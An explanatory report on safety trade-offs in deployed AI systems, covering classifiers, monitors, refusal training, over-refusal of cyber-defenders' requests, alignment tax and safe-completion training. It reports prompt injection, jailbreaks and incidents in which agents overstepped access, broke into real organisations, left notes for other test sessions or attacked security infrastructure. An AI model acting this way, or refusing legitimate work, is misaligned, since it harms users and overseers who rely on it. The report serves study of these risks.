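# Safety trade-offs in deployed AI systems: how refusal training, guardrails and new capabilities affect one another

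## The parts of a deployed AI system and where safety measures sit

A deployed AI system is an AI model together with everything a company puts around it to make a usable product. In a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, the model is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in response to text. The system also includes filters, written instructions, connections to other software, access rules, logs, and the people who use and supervise the product. Safety measures can be placed in any of these parts. In refusal training, developers train the model to decline requests they consider harmful. Guardrails are safety measures that run outside the model while the product is in use.

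Model-level alignment and system-level safety have related aims, and writers on AI often conflate them. Model-level alignment is training that makes the model itself behave as intended, including declining harmful requests and staying within the user's wishes. System-level safety concerns whether the deployed product as a whole avoids causing harm, taking into account its filters, tools, permissions, users and operators. Progress on one can help or hinder the other, depending largely on where each measure sits and what information reaches it.

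### One request from start to finish

Suppose an engineer at a small company asks a coding assistant to check whether a login bug that a customer reported could let an attacker in, fix the bug, and then email the customer. The assistant is an agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by running code or sending messages.

Her text may first go through an input classifier. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. This one can use only the text of the request and perhaps the earlier conversation. That text doesn't show whether the engineer works for the company that owns the login page, since an intruder who had stolen the code could type the same sentence.

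The product then combines the request with its system instructions, in which the operator states what the assistant is for and what it should leave alone (for example, "work only in the test copy of the site"). Because these instructions are just more text for the model to read, not a separate check, they work only to the extent that training has made the model follow them.

The model receives more of the text than any other part of the system, including the instructions, the request, the code it opens and the customer's bug report. Refusal training takes effect in the model. But the model cannot independently confirm who wrote a passage or whether it is true. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which material an agent reads contains hidden instructions that the agent may obey as if its user had given them. One sentence planted in the bug report could be enough to cause this.

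The model acts by writing a tool call, a structured command such as "run this test", which other software, often called the harness, carries out. The harness can check each command first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a document on the release of the company's GPT-6 Astra model, describes one such check, auto-review, which can deny a command. A check on single commands receives the exact command but much less information about its purpose. This makes some commands hard to judge, since deleting a file can be routine in one task and disastrous in another.

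A permission check determines whether an account may perform a particular action on a particular resource. Conventional software runs the check, and clever wording in a request cannot change the result. But the check enforces only the rules that someone has written. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a case from Australia in which a user asked an agent whether it could move him up the waitlist for a gym class. The gym's booking software did not check whether one customer was entitled to cancel another's place. The agent tested this weakness by removing the person at the front of the queue, and could not restore the booking when the user told it to.

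An output classifier checks the assistant's final answer. It can catch dangerous text even when the request seemed harmless, but an assistant working as an agent may already have changed code or sent emails by then.

A monitor covers longer stretches of activity. In one setup that OpenAI describes, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and flag possible problems to automated investigators, which are slower and cost more to run. These review the tool actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events, so they can detect a theft carried out through ten commands that each look harmless. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. That is quick for an investigation, but an agent can act faster, so for the released version of Astra the company also runs classifiers that can stop a task automatically.

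The final check is a person. If the monitor pauses Astra in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before work continues. If another company's software calls the model directly, the task stops. The engineer knows whose login page it is and why she asked, which no earlier step could establish. But she can judge the action only from what is on her screen, which may be a single line of a command she does not fully understand.

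### Good models in bad systems, and the reverse

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express the behaviour of a deployed product, B, as f(M, S, C). M is the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), S is the scaffolding (which includes prompts, memory, interface and tools), and C is the context (the users, the task and the oversight). Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine two medical products with identical weights. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first reply. The other makes the model collect the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Because the weights are identical, testing M alone would not reveal this difference in behaviour.

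The same paper also reports an experiment with three leading models, four scaffolds and 180 transcripts. Adding a prompt to help users check the model's answers raised one model to the top of the scale but had no measurable effect on another. The value of a scaffold therefore depends on which model it wraps, so assessing the scaffold alone is not enough either.

A system can be unsafe even when its model behaves reasonably well. Lu and Bengio summarise three incidents that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed in 2026. In security exercises run by outside parties, Claude agents were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left the machines online, and the agents got into three real organisations through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. In one incident, a newer model concluded that its target was probably real and stopped, which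 is roughly what a developer would hope for, but an organisation had still been broken into. The description of the model as well-behaved also needs some qualification, because Lu and Bengio read the agents' written reasoning in many of the recent incidents as showing a sense of wrongdoing that the agents then explained away.

A system can also be safe when the model inside it is not. The essay *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a system whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". However capable or malicious the model is, the worst it can do through those outputs is give a wrong label. This restriction gives up nearly everything else the model could do, and it keeps the system safe only while nothing important depends on the label. If the same two outputs controlled a valve in a chemical plant, the model's behaviour would matter again.

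### Misses, false positives and completed tasks

A comparison of safeguards should count misses, false positives and the legitimate tasks that users complete. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful request that a safeguard lets through. A false positive is a harmless request that it blocks, usually called over-refusal when the model itself refuses. Completed tasks need a separate count because the number of false positives alone does not determine how many tasks users complete. A user whose request is blocked may rephrase it and succeed, but a single false positive late in an agent's work can waste hours. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may halt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

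Most classifiers give each request a score, s, and block it when s reaches a threshold, t. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests with s < t, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones with s ≥ t. Lowering t never raises the miss rate and never lowers the false positive rate, so changing t moves the classifier along a fixed trade-off between the two.

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 requests about computer security are harmful. At one threshold, the classifier blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 500 of the harmless ones. At a lower threshold, it blocks 97 harmful requests and 1,500 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold therefore results in seven fewer misses but 1,000 more false positives. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is, which can't be determined from the classifier's properties.

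A better classifier can improve the trade-off itself. It might block the same 97 harmful requests but only 500 harmless ones, instead of 1,500. More information about the user can also improve the trade-off, without any change to the classifier. For example, the provider might have established that a third of the harmless requests, and none of the harmful ones, come from security staff at firms it has checked. If those staff had been getting a third of the false positives, exempting them from the strict threshold would reduce false positives from 1,500 to 1,000, while misses would stay at three.

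Developers often publish figures for only one side of the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. On OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This cannot show that the trade-off improved, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. In the document reporting these results, OpenAI also says it expects the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, claims that Astra both handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. It calls this a "Pareto improvement", meaning a gain on one measure with no loss on the other. The overview gives no figures for this claim, so the claim is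 less well supported than the refusal rates.

### Is safety a property of the model?

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) centrally argues that for some kinds of misuse, no better classifier can be built. Its main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or plant malicious software. A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker has no reason to show the model. Because the harmful and harmless requests have the same text, they receive the same score, and any threshold blocks both or neither. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse legitimate email requests too.

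The pattern goes beyond email. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading frame afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content raised vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes a case in which the legitimate answer itself may give away harmful information. A model that must not attack software builds a secure chat application and works around a flaw it has come across, and the workaround may reveal where the flaw is.

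Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output. For example, the established defences against phishing are email scanners and lists of dangerous links, which apply whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour reviewing accounts after the event, because a reviewer can examine hundreds of queries together, and sometimes the finished attack as well, while the model has to assess one query at a time.

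Narayanan and Kapoor apply their claim mainly to misuse, and think it holds less strongly for accidents and prompt injection. They exempt child sexual abuse material, which is wrong whatever anyone does with it, and memorised copyrighted text. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it because a model cannot know whether the person in the picture agreed. Many developers have their models refuse all requests for nude images, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. The model lacks the same kind of information in both cases, but wrongly refusing a legitimate request does more harm when the request is for an email.

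Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the model and sometimes at the system or its context, and that ruling out either is unhelpful. This claim is modest, and Narayanan and Kapoor nearly concede it when they say that aligning models is not useless. The case for it looks stronger now than it did in 2024, however, because models have begun to act as agents. A model that writes one email has only a fragment of an attack in its context, while an agent that probes a network, writes the code to break in and runs it has most of the attack there and may lack only the knowledge of whether the target's owner agreed.

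AI systems can also cause harm that no user requested, and whether they do depends a great deal on the model's own behaviour. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking test and gave models the opportunity to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Because only the model differed, the test is a good way to show that the model matters. The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, since OpenAI was testing its own product in a simulation without the safeguards it uses in production. Anthropic's incidents provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In one of them an older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, whereas the newer model stopped, but two incidents are not a controlled comparison.

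Another point against Narayanan and Kapoor is that a provider can supply some of the missing context. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Because the system gathers the information and the model acts on it, asking which level the safety sits at is rather artificial. This does not solve the phishing case, since someone with a new account and a clean history can still ask for an email without revealing the link.

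Narayanan and Kapoor want the primary defences outside the model, where they can guard against users with bad purposes. OpenAI is concerned with models that overstep what well-meaning users want, and it calls alignment "the primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer. Amelia Glaese, a research vice-president at the company, told reporters that the more models can do autonomously, the more people must be able to trust them, according to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Both positions can be right because they address different risks. For example, an agent that never exceeds its user's wishes will still write a phishing email if the user asks for one.

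### Accidents in which no part fails

Engineers knew long before language models that good parts don't guarantee a safe system. System safety, a discipline that developed around aircraft, spacecraft and industrial plants, treats safety as a property of a whole system in its environment. Its best-known statement for software is by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses, so neither property implies the other.

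Leveson's standard example is the Mars Polar Lander. When its landing legs unfolded during descent, they produced spurious signals, as expected. The onboard software treated the signals as a landing and shut off the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. More reliable legs or software would not have prevented this, because both had met their requirements. The designers had not accounted for how the two would interact. She calls this a component interaction accident, in contrast to a component failure accident, in which something breaks.

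A partly similar case occurred at OpenAI in 2026. Agents under test, which should have worked independently, shared a service for installing software packages and found they could leave notes in it for agents in other test sessions. Lu and Bengio classify the shared service as excessive or poorly defined access. The later stages of the episode, in which agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, did involve real software flaws, so it is a mixed case.

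Leveson also separates a system's mission from the constraints on how it may carry out that mission. A chemical plant's mission is to make chemicals, and one constraint is that it must not poison the neighbours. A plant that produces on schedule while leaking toxins is reliable but unsafe. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that AI developers lose this distinction when they treat a system that meets its intent as a safe one. Safety constraints can also conflict with each other. For example, the doors of an automated train must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency.

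Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies this tradition to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had published shortly before. The experts defined the safety of an AI system as the avoidance of harmful outputs, and a system as one or more models plus components such as interfaces and content filters. Dobbe objects that this definition leaves out the users, operators and working rules. Following Leveson, he holds that reliable models are neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Malicious users can do harm with face recognition because it is accurate. Weather models used in aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying stays safe because live measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes.

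He concludes that safe general-purpose AI is an oxymoron, because a claim about safety needs a context and a general-purpose model has no fixed one. His premises do not support a conclusion that strong, since a general model inside a narrow product does have a context, as the hot-dog program shows. They do imply that a developer cannot vouch for the safety of deployments it has never examined. Even this weaker conclusion is uncomfortable for companies that sell one model to thousands of businesses.

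Safeguards can also cause accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable where parts interact in unforeseen ways and are so tightly linked that trouble spreads before operators understand it. He thought extra safety devices add complexity and may cause the next accident. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) retell one such case in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's point about redundancy but reject his view that such accidents are inevitable, because designers can also remove hazards, simplify, or loosen the links between parts. Air traffic control loosens these links by keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller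 has time to correct a mistake. In the coding assistant, designers might remove a hazard by taking away the email tool and letting the engineer write to the customer herself. Security engineers call this least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the authority its task requires. It avoids the added complexity of another filter, but the assistant can no longer do one part of her request.

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangerous interactions in advance. As Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook*, the method assumes that accidents can come from unsafe interactions among components even when none of them has failed. An analyst maps which parts of a system control which others, then asks what happens if each control action is taken wrongly, too late or not at all. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the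 method to a published scenario for keeping an AI system under control and found that it can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. This was a paper analysis of a single scenario, and it doesn't show that STPA reduces accidents. The method does make analysts treat a safeguard's intervention as a possible hazard. If the monitor never sends its stop command, an agent may carry on with a break-in. If the monitor sends one by mistake while the coding assistant is halfway through replacing the login system, the company's customers may be locked out.

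## Refusal training and the legitimate requests it blocks

The coding assistant can also stop working because the model refuses to continue. A model trained to refuse requests to break into a system may also refuse to check whether a login bug lets an attacker in, because the two requests look similar. Such over-refusal is a side effect of the training that prevents misuse, and how often it happens depends on how developers carry out that training.

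### How developers train a model to refuse

Training usually starts with examples. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a suitable refusal, and adjust the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce that refusal. This is supervised fine-tuning. For N examples, it minimises

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a request, yᵢ is the response the developers want, and p is the probability that the model produces it. The formula contains no term for harm. It rewards the model for reproducing the examples, so the model has to pick up the difference between harmful and harmless requests from the examples themselves.

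Preference training usually comes next. People, or another AI system, compare pairs of answers to the same request, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model towards answers with high scores. Since the most helpful answer is not always the safest, developers often train separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. A textbook by Roitman (2026), *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives the usual way to combine the two scores:

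R = αR_helpful + (1 − α)R_safety

Roitman gives 0.6 to 0.8 as the typical range for α, and a higher α gives helpfulness more weight. Suppose helpfulness and safety are each scored from 0 to 1. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, a full answer to a borderline request scores 0.9 and 0.5, and a full answer to a plainly harmful request scores 0.9 and 0. At α = 0.3, refusing has the higher weighted total in both cases. At α = 0.5, the borderline answer totals 0.70, compared with 0.55 for refusing and 0.45 for the harmful answer. At α = 0.7, even the harmful answer has a higher total than refusing, at 0.63 compared with 0.37.

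These scores are invented, and a real reward model can score a dangerous answer far below zero, so using α = 0.7 does not necessarily reward harm. But when the scores are added, enough helpfulness can outweigh a fixed amount of harm, and the same α applies to every kind of request.

The alternative is to set a floor for safety and maximise helpfulness above it:

maximise E[R_helpful] subject to E[R_safety] ≥ τ

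Here E is the average over requests and answers, and τ is the floor. Developers can enforce the floor by giving safety an adjustable weight, λ, which rises while average safety is below τ and falls while it is above. This is equivalent to the weighted reward with α = 1/(1 + λ), except that developers choose the level of safety and the weight is adjusted during training. The floor applies only to the average, so with τ = 0.95 a model could give completely unsafe answers to 50 requests in 1,000 and still meet it, provided the other 950 answers all scored 1.

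OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about a written policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the steps. Developers give a model a request together with the company's policy on that kind of harm, and the model reasons about the policy before it answers. Another model, which also has the policy, discards the examples with unsafe answers. Developers then remove the policy text from the remaining requests and fine-tune on those examples, so the model learns to apply the rules without being shown them. After that, they train the model with reinforcement learning.

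All of these methods make some responses more likely and others less likely, but none can guarantee a particular response. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) note in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that training data cover only a sparse sample of an effectively unlimited range of interactions. A model's response to an unfamiliar request depends on the patterns it has learned from familiar ones.

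### Why a model can learn wording instead of intent

A model has to infer a user's intent from the wording of the request. In the training examples, words such as "exploit" and "payload" are likely to appear mostly in harmful requests, so a model that refuses whatever resembles those requests can reach almost as low a training loss as one that infers intent. The two models behave differently only on harmless requests that sound harmful and harmful requests that sound innocent. If the training set has few of these, training does little to favour the model that infers intent.

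Yuan and colleagues describe two prompts requesting the same electrical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered in full when the prompt was worded like a physics exercise, but refused a blunter request for how to light the charge. A fireworks technician who sent the blunt prompt would have been wrongly refused, while a bomb-maker who sent the technical one would have got the answer. For any given user, at least one of the two responses was wrong.

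### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

Cybersecurity is especially prone to this problem because defenders study the same programs and techniques that attackers use. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models refuse defenders' requests. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluates models. They used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender, so the study counts every refusal as a mistake.

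Of the three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct refused 6.6%. Together they refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. They refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (closing off weaknesses in a computer's configuration), 34.3% for analysing malicious software, 22.7% for assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% for responding to an attack. They refused no requests to analyse logs, a task that shares little vocabulary with attacking.

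Prompts with attack-like vocabulary, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", were refused 30.5% of the time, against 11.2% for other prompts, a ratio of 2.72. Campbell and colleagues describe the other prompts as semantically equivalent, but they sorted real prompts by keyword rather than constructing matched pairs. Students who used the word "payload" were probably asking for different things from students who did not, so the ratio is an association and may overstate the effect of the words themselves.

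The models also seem to have responded to more than individual words. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the attack terms and statements of authorisation scored 0.572. One given embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, scored 0.827. This result fits poorly with Campbell (2026), *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary on Scale's website where the refusals are attributed to surface-level word cues. The result suggests that the models refuse requests whose overall meaning is close to that of harmful requests. That hardly helps defenders, because their requests are often close in meaning to an attacker's.

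Surprisingly, the models refused more often when students said that they were on the defending team or in a sanctioned competition (21.8% of the time, against 11.6% without such statements). When the researchers had a language model remove the statements and keep the technical request, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. (They describe the prompts they rewrote as "refused", but a starting rate of 21.8% implies that the models had answered some of them.) Because the technical requests stayed the same, this test is better evidence of cause than the keyword comparison.

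However, the experiment was small. The published percentages imply that only about 125 prompts contained a statement of authorisation, so the fall amounts to roughly ten fewer refusals. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50% for prompts with both attack terms and authorisation statements, appears to be based on about ten prompts. The rewriting was also imperfect. In the published example, a student wanted a tool that tries default passwords across a network, "to train our cyber athletes", and the new version gave the purpose as enhancing "our skills".

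Campbell and colleagues offer two possible explanations. A statement of authorisation may mark a request as sensitive, or the models may have learned that people trying to get round safety training often make false claims of this kind. A model cannot check the claim, so giving it little weight is reasonable. Counting it against the user makes sense only if dishonest users make such claims more often than honest ones, and a dataset of honest users cannot show whether they do. Providers can avoid relying on the claim by checking users' identities outside the conversation.

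The researchers calculated the 12.2% figure using a program that identified refusals by searching for set phrases. Some of these, such as warnings that something "could be used for" harm, can also appear in a full answer. On a sample of 200 responses, the program counted 50% as refusals and human readers counted 35%. The sample must have contained a much higher share of refusals than the full data, so it cannot be used to correct the 12.2% figure, but it suggests that the figure is too high. The figure also combines flat refusals, polite deflections and vague advice, although Campbell's summary describes them all as outright refusals.

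All three models date from 2024. The researchers looked at single exchanges, so they did not count students who rephrased a request and succeeded. An agent in the middle of a task may have no chance to rephrase. The researchers also planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but report no result. The study is good evidence that these models refused legitimate defensive work, but weak evidence of how much the refusals hindered the defenders.

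### The same lesson taught in different ways

Campbell and colleagues tested finished products, so they could not tell which part of the training had caused the refusals. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three open models themselves, using three methods. The first was plain supervised fine-tuning, the second added written reasoning about why each request was safe or harmful, and the third was ORPO, a form of preference training that makes a chosen response more likely relative to a rejected one.

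They tested the models on two collections of harmful prompts, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, many of them disguised to get past safety training. To measure over-refusal, they used 250 prompts from XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Lower numbers are better in every column of the table.

| Model and training | StrongREJECT attacks that succeeded | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
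|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before safety training | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, fine-tuning | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama, fine-tuning with reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, before safety training | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, fine-tuning | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, fine-tuning with reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
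| Qwen3-8B, before safety training | 33.3% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, fine-tuning with reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Plain fine-tuning left many attacks working and made the models refuse between 36% and 62% of the harmless requests. With reasoning added, all three models refused fewer harmless requests and resisted more of the StrongREJECT attacks. Changing α alone would not be expected to improve both. On WildJailbreak, however, the reasoning made little difference. ORPO stopped far more of those attacks but still refused about a third of the harmless requests.

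ORPO's results are not exactly comparable with those of the other methods. ORPO needs a rejected response for every prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the other two methods used 20,000, of which 16,000 were harmless. The share of harmless examples could affect over-refusal. XSTest also consists entirely of misleading prompts, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the models would refuse harmless prompts in ordinary use. Roitman suggests keeping refusals of harmless prompts below 5%. Of the nine safety-trained versions, only Gemma trained with reasoning did so on this deliberately hard test.

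Nguyen and colleagues also looked for refusal inside the networks. They averaged each model's internal activity separately for harmful and harmless prompts, and took the difference as the model's "refusal direction". They then copied the activity of single components from one run into another to see which ones changed the outcome. Training with reasoning produced a distinct pattern in all three models. In Llama and Qwen, for example, the refusal signal grew gradually from layer to layer, but with the other two methods it peaked partway through and then declined.

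In Gemma, plain fine-tuning and ORPO both spread refusal fairly evenly over the components that Nguyen and colleagues tested. They connect this spread to the high over-refusal of both versions, though a pattern in one model is weak evidence. They wanted refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, safety gains that do not reduce general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits. No method they tested achieved all three. Over-refusal is one of the faults developers would want to correct this way, so training that protects refusals against tampering may also make mistaken refusals harder to remove.

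Other studies have traced refusal in particular models to a small number of components, which has encouraged the view that safety training adds only a thin layer to an otherwise unchanged model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation and safety failures, warns that finding some refusal components in one place does not show that safety as a whole is an added filter. In several recent experiments, training a model to refuse also impaired its other abilities, which would not be expected if the layer were so thin.

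### Reasoning ability lost to safety training

An alignment tax is capability or usefulness that a model loses through safety training. The idea is older than chatbots. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) recounts earlier findings that training image classifiers to resist manipulated pictures reduced their accuracy. It also describes early work on language models in which preference training reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. Over-refusal is a separate problem, because the model declines a task it may be able to do rather than trying it and doing worse.

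In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that refusal training sharply reduced the accuracy of a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. They fine-tuned the model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 examples, each with a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a flat refusal. Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8% of those tested, but average accuracy in mathematics and science fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. This was lower than the 40.8% that the original model scored before it was trained to reason. With 1,000 examples that contained longer reasoning, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but 30.8% of answers were still harmful.

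The experiment also shows that adding a capability can weaken safety. The ordinary model gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time, and reasoning training raised this to 60.4%. This undid much of the earlier safety training, so the developers needed another round of it.

Huang and colleagues wrote that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, later suspected a more specific cause, that the damage came from training a model on text unlike its own. When they fine-tuned a smaller model, s1.1-7B, on three existing safety datasets, its average accuracy fell from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%. They then had the model restate the datasets' reasoning and answers in its own words, and trained a fresh copy on the result. Its average accuracy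 fell only to between 42.3% and 48.7%.

The largest recovery was on the short-refusal data, where accuracy rose from 18.5% to 48.7%, while the average score on three safety tests fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. Much of the original loss therefore came from the style of the examples rather than from refusing itself. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, so some developers may be doing far more safety training than they need. *ThinkSafe* (2026) takes a similar approach, steering a model towards refusal so that it generates its own safety examples.

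Another approach changes the training steps themselves. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) train on safety and reasoning examples together. Each group of examples produces a gradient, a list of the changes to the weights that would improve performance on that group. If g_s is the safety gradient and g_r the reasoning gradient, a negative product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ means that the safety change would make reasoning worse. The method then replaces g_s with

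g̃_s = g_s − (min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

which removes the conflicting part. In a toy model with two weights, suppose the reasoning examples call for raising the first weight by 1, while the safety examples call for lowering it by 1 and raising the second weight by 2. The method drops the change to the first weight and keeps the change to the second.

Sun and colleagues say that this effectively eliminates the safety tax, and they report less over-refusal in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion weights. Mathematically, however, the correction cancels the loss only to a first approximation in each small step, and it protects only the abilities that the reasoning examples exercise. When reasoning and safety conflict severely, it also removes much of the safety signal. To limit this, the method favours reasoning examples that conflict least with safety, but this may leave the abilities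 most at risk with the least protection.

These results do not show how large the loss is in commercial products. Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on safety data alone, which is a crude version of what large developers do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* defines the loss as "inevitable", but the size of the recoveries is evidence against this. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

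### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI changed what it rewards. For GPT-5, released in 2025, it replaced refusal training with safe-completion training, which scores the safety of the model's answer instead of asking whether the request is acceptable. According to Yuan and colleagues, fine-tuning first teaches the model three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without the dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

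r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative.

With the earlier invented scores, a full answer to a plainly harmful request now earns 0.9 × 0 = 0, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation. A bare refusal earns 0.1, and one with good alternatives might earn 0.6. The borderline answer earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the model does better by offering alternatives. Safety is still not an absolute limit, because an answer with a mild violation (h = 0.9, s = 0.8) earns 0.72, more than a refusal with good alternatives.

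OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity. The earlier version required the model to refuse requests that came too close to seeking instructions for wrongdoing. The new version forbids answers that would materially lower the barrier to harm, so the model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work. Some of the benefit to users therefore comes from allowing more answers, a change OpenAI could have made without a new training method.

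Yuan and colleagues built two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. Another model graded their answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts, where the intent is unclear. Safety stayed about the same overall on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts, but it declined slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity. Helpfulness, graded from 1 to 4, rose slightly for benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point for malicious ones.

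Human reviewers, who did not have OpenAI's policy, compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They judged 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained answers. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%. The reviewers' judgments are useful support because the automatic grader applied much the same standards that the training had rewarded.

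The differences between released models were larger. GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points more often on malicious ones. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 was also newer, more capable and trained on different data, so these figures do not isolate the effect of safe-completion training.

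The results suggest that safe completions improve the trade-off, but the rise in helpfulness overstates what legitimate users gain. The grading scale gives a flat refusal 1 point, general safety advice 2, and a concrete alternative 3. A model can therefore score much higher on malicious prompts by refusing more constructively. Benign and dual-use prompts matter more to the engineer with the login bug, and the controlled experiment found only small gains on those. Yuan and colleagues also scored helpfulness only for answers that the grader had judged safe.

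In the pyrotechnics example, GPT-5 refused to give the electrical details even when the prompt read like a physics exercise. It referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft questions for a supplier. The new training made this answer safer than o3's if the user is building a bomb, but less helpful if the user is a licensed technician. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later method, deliberately leaves unchanged which requests a model refuses, but makes the refusals more explanatory and constructive. Users may find these refusals less frustrating, but they still don't get the help they asked for.

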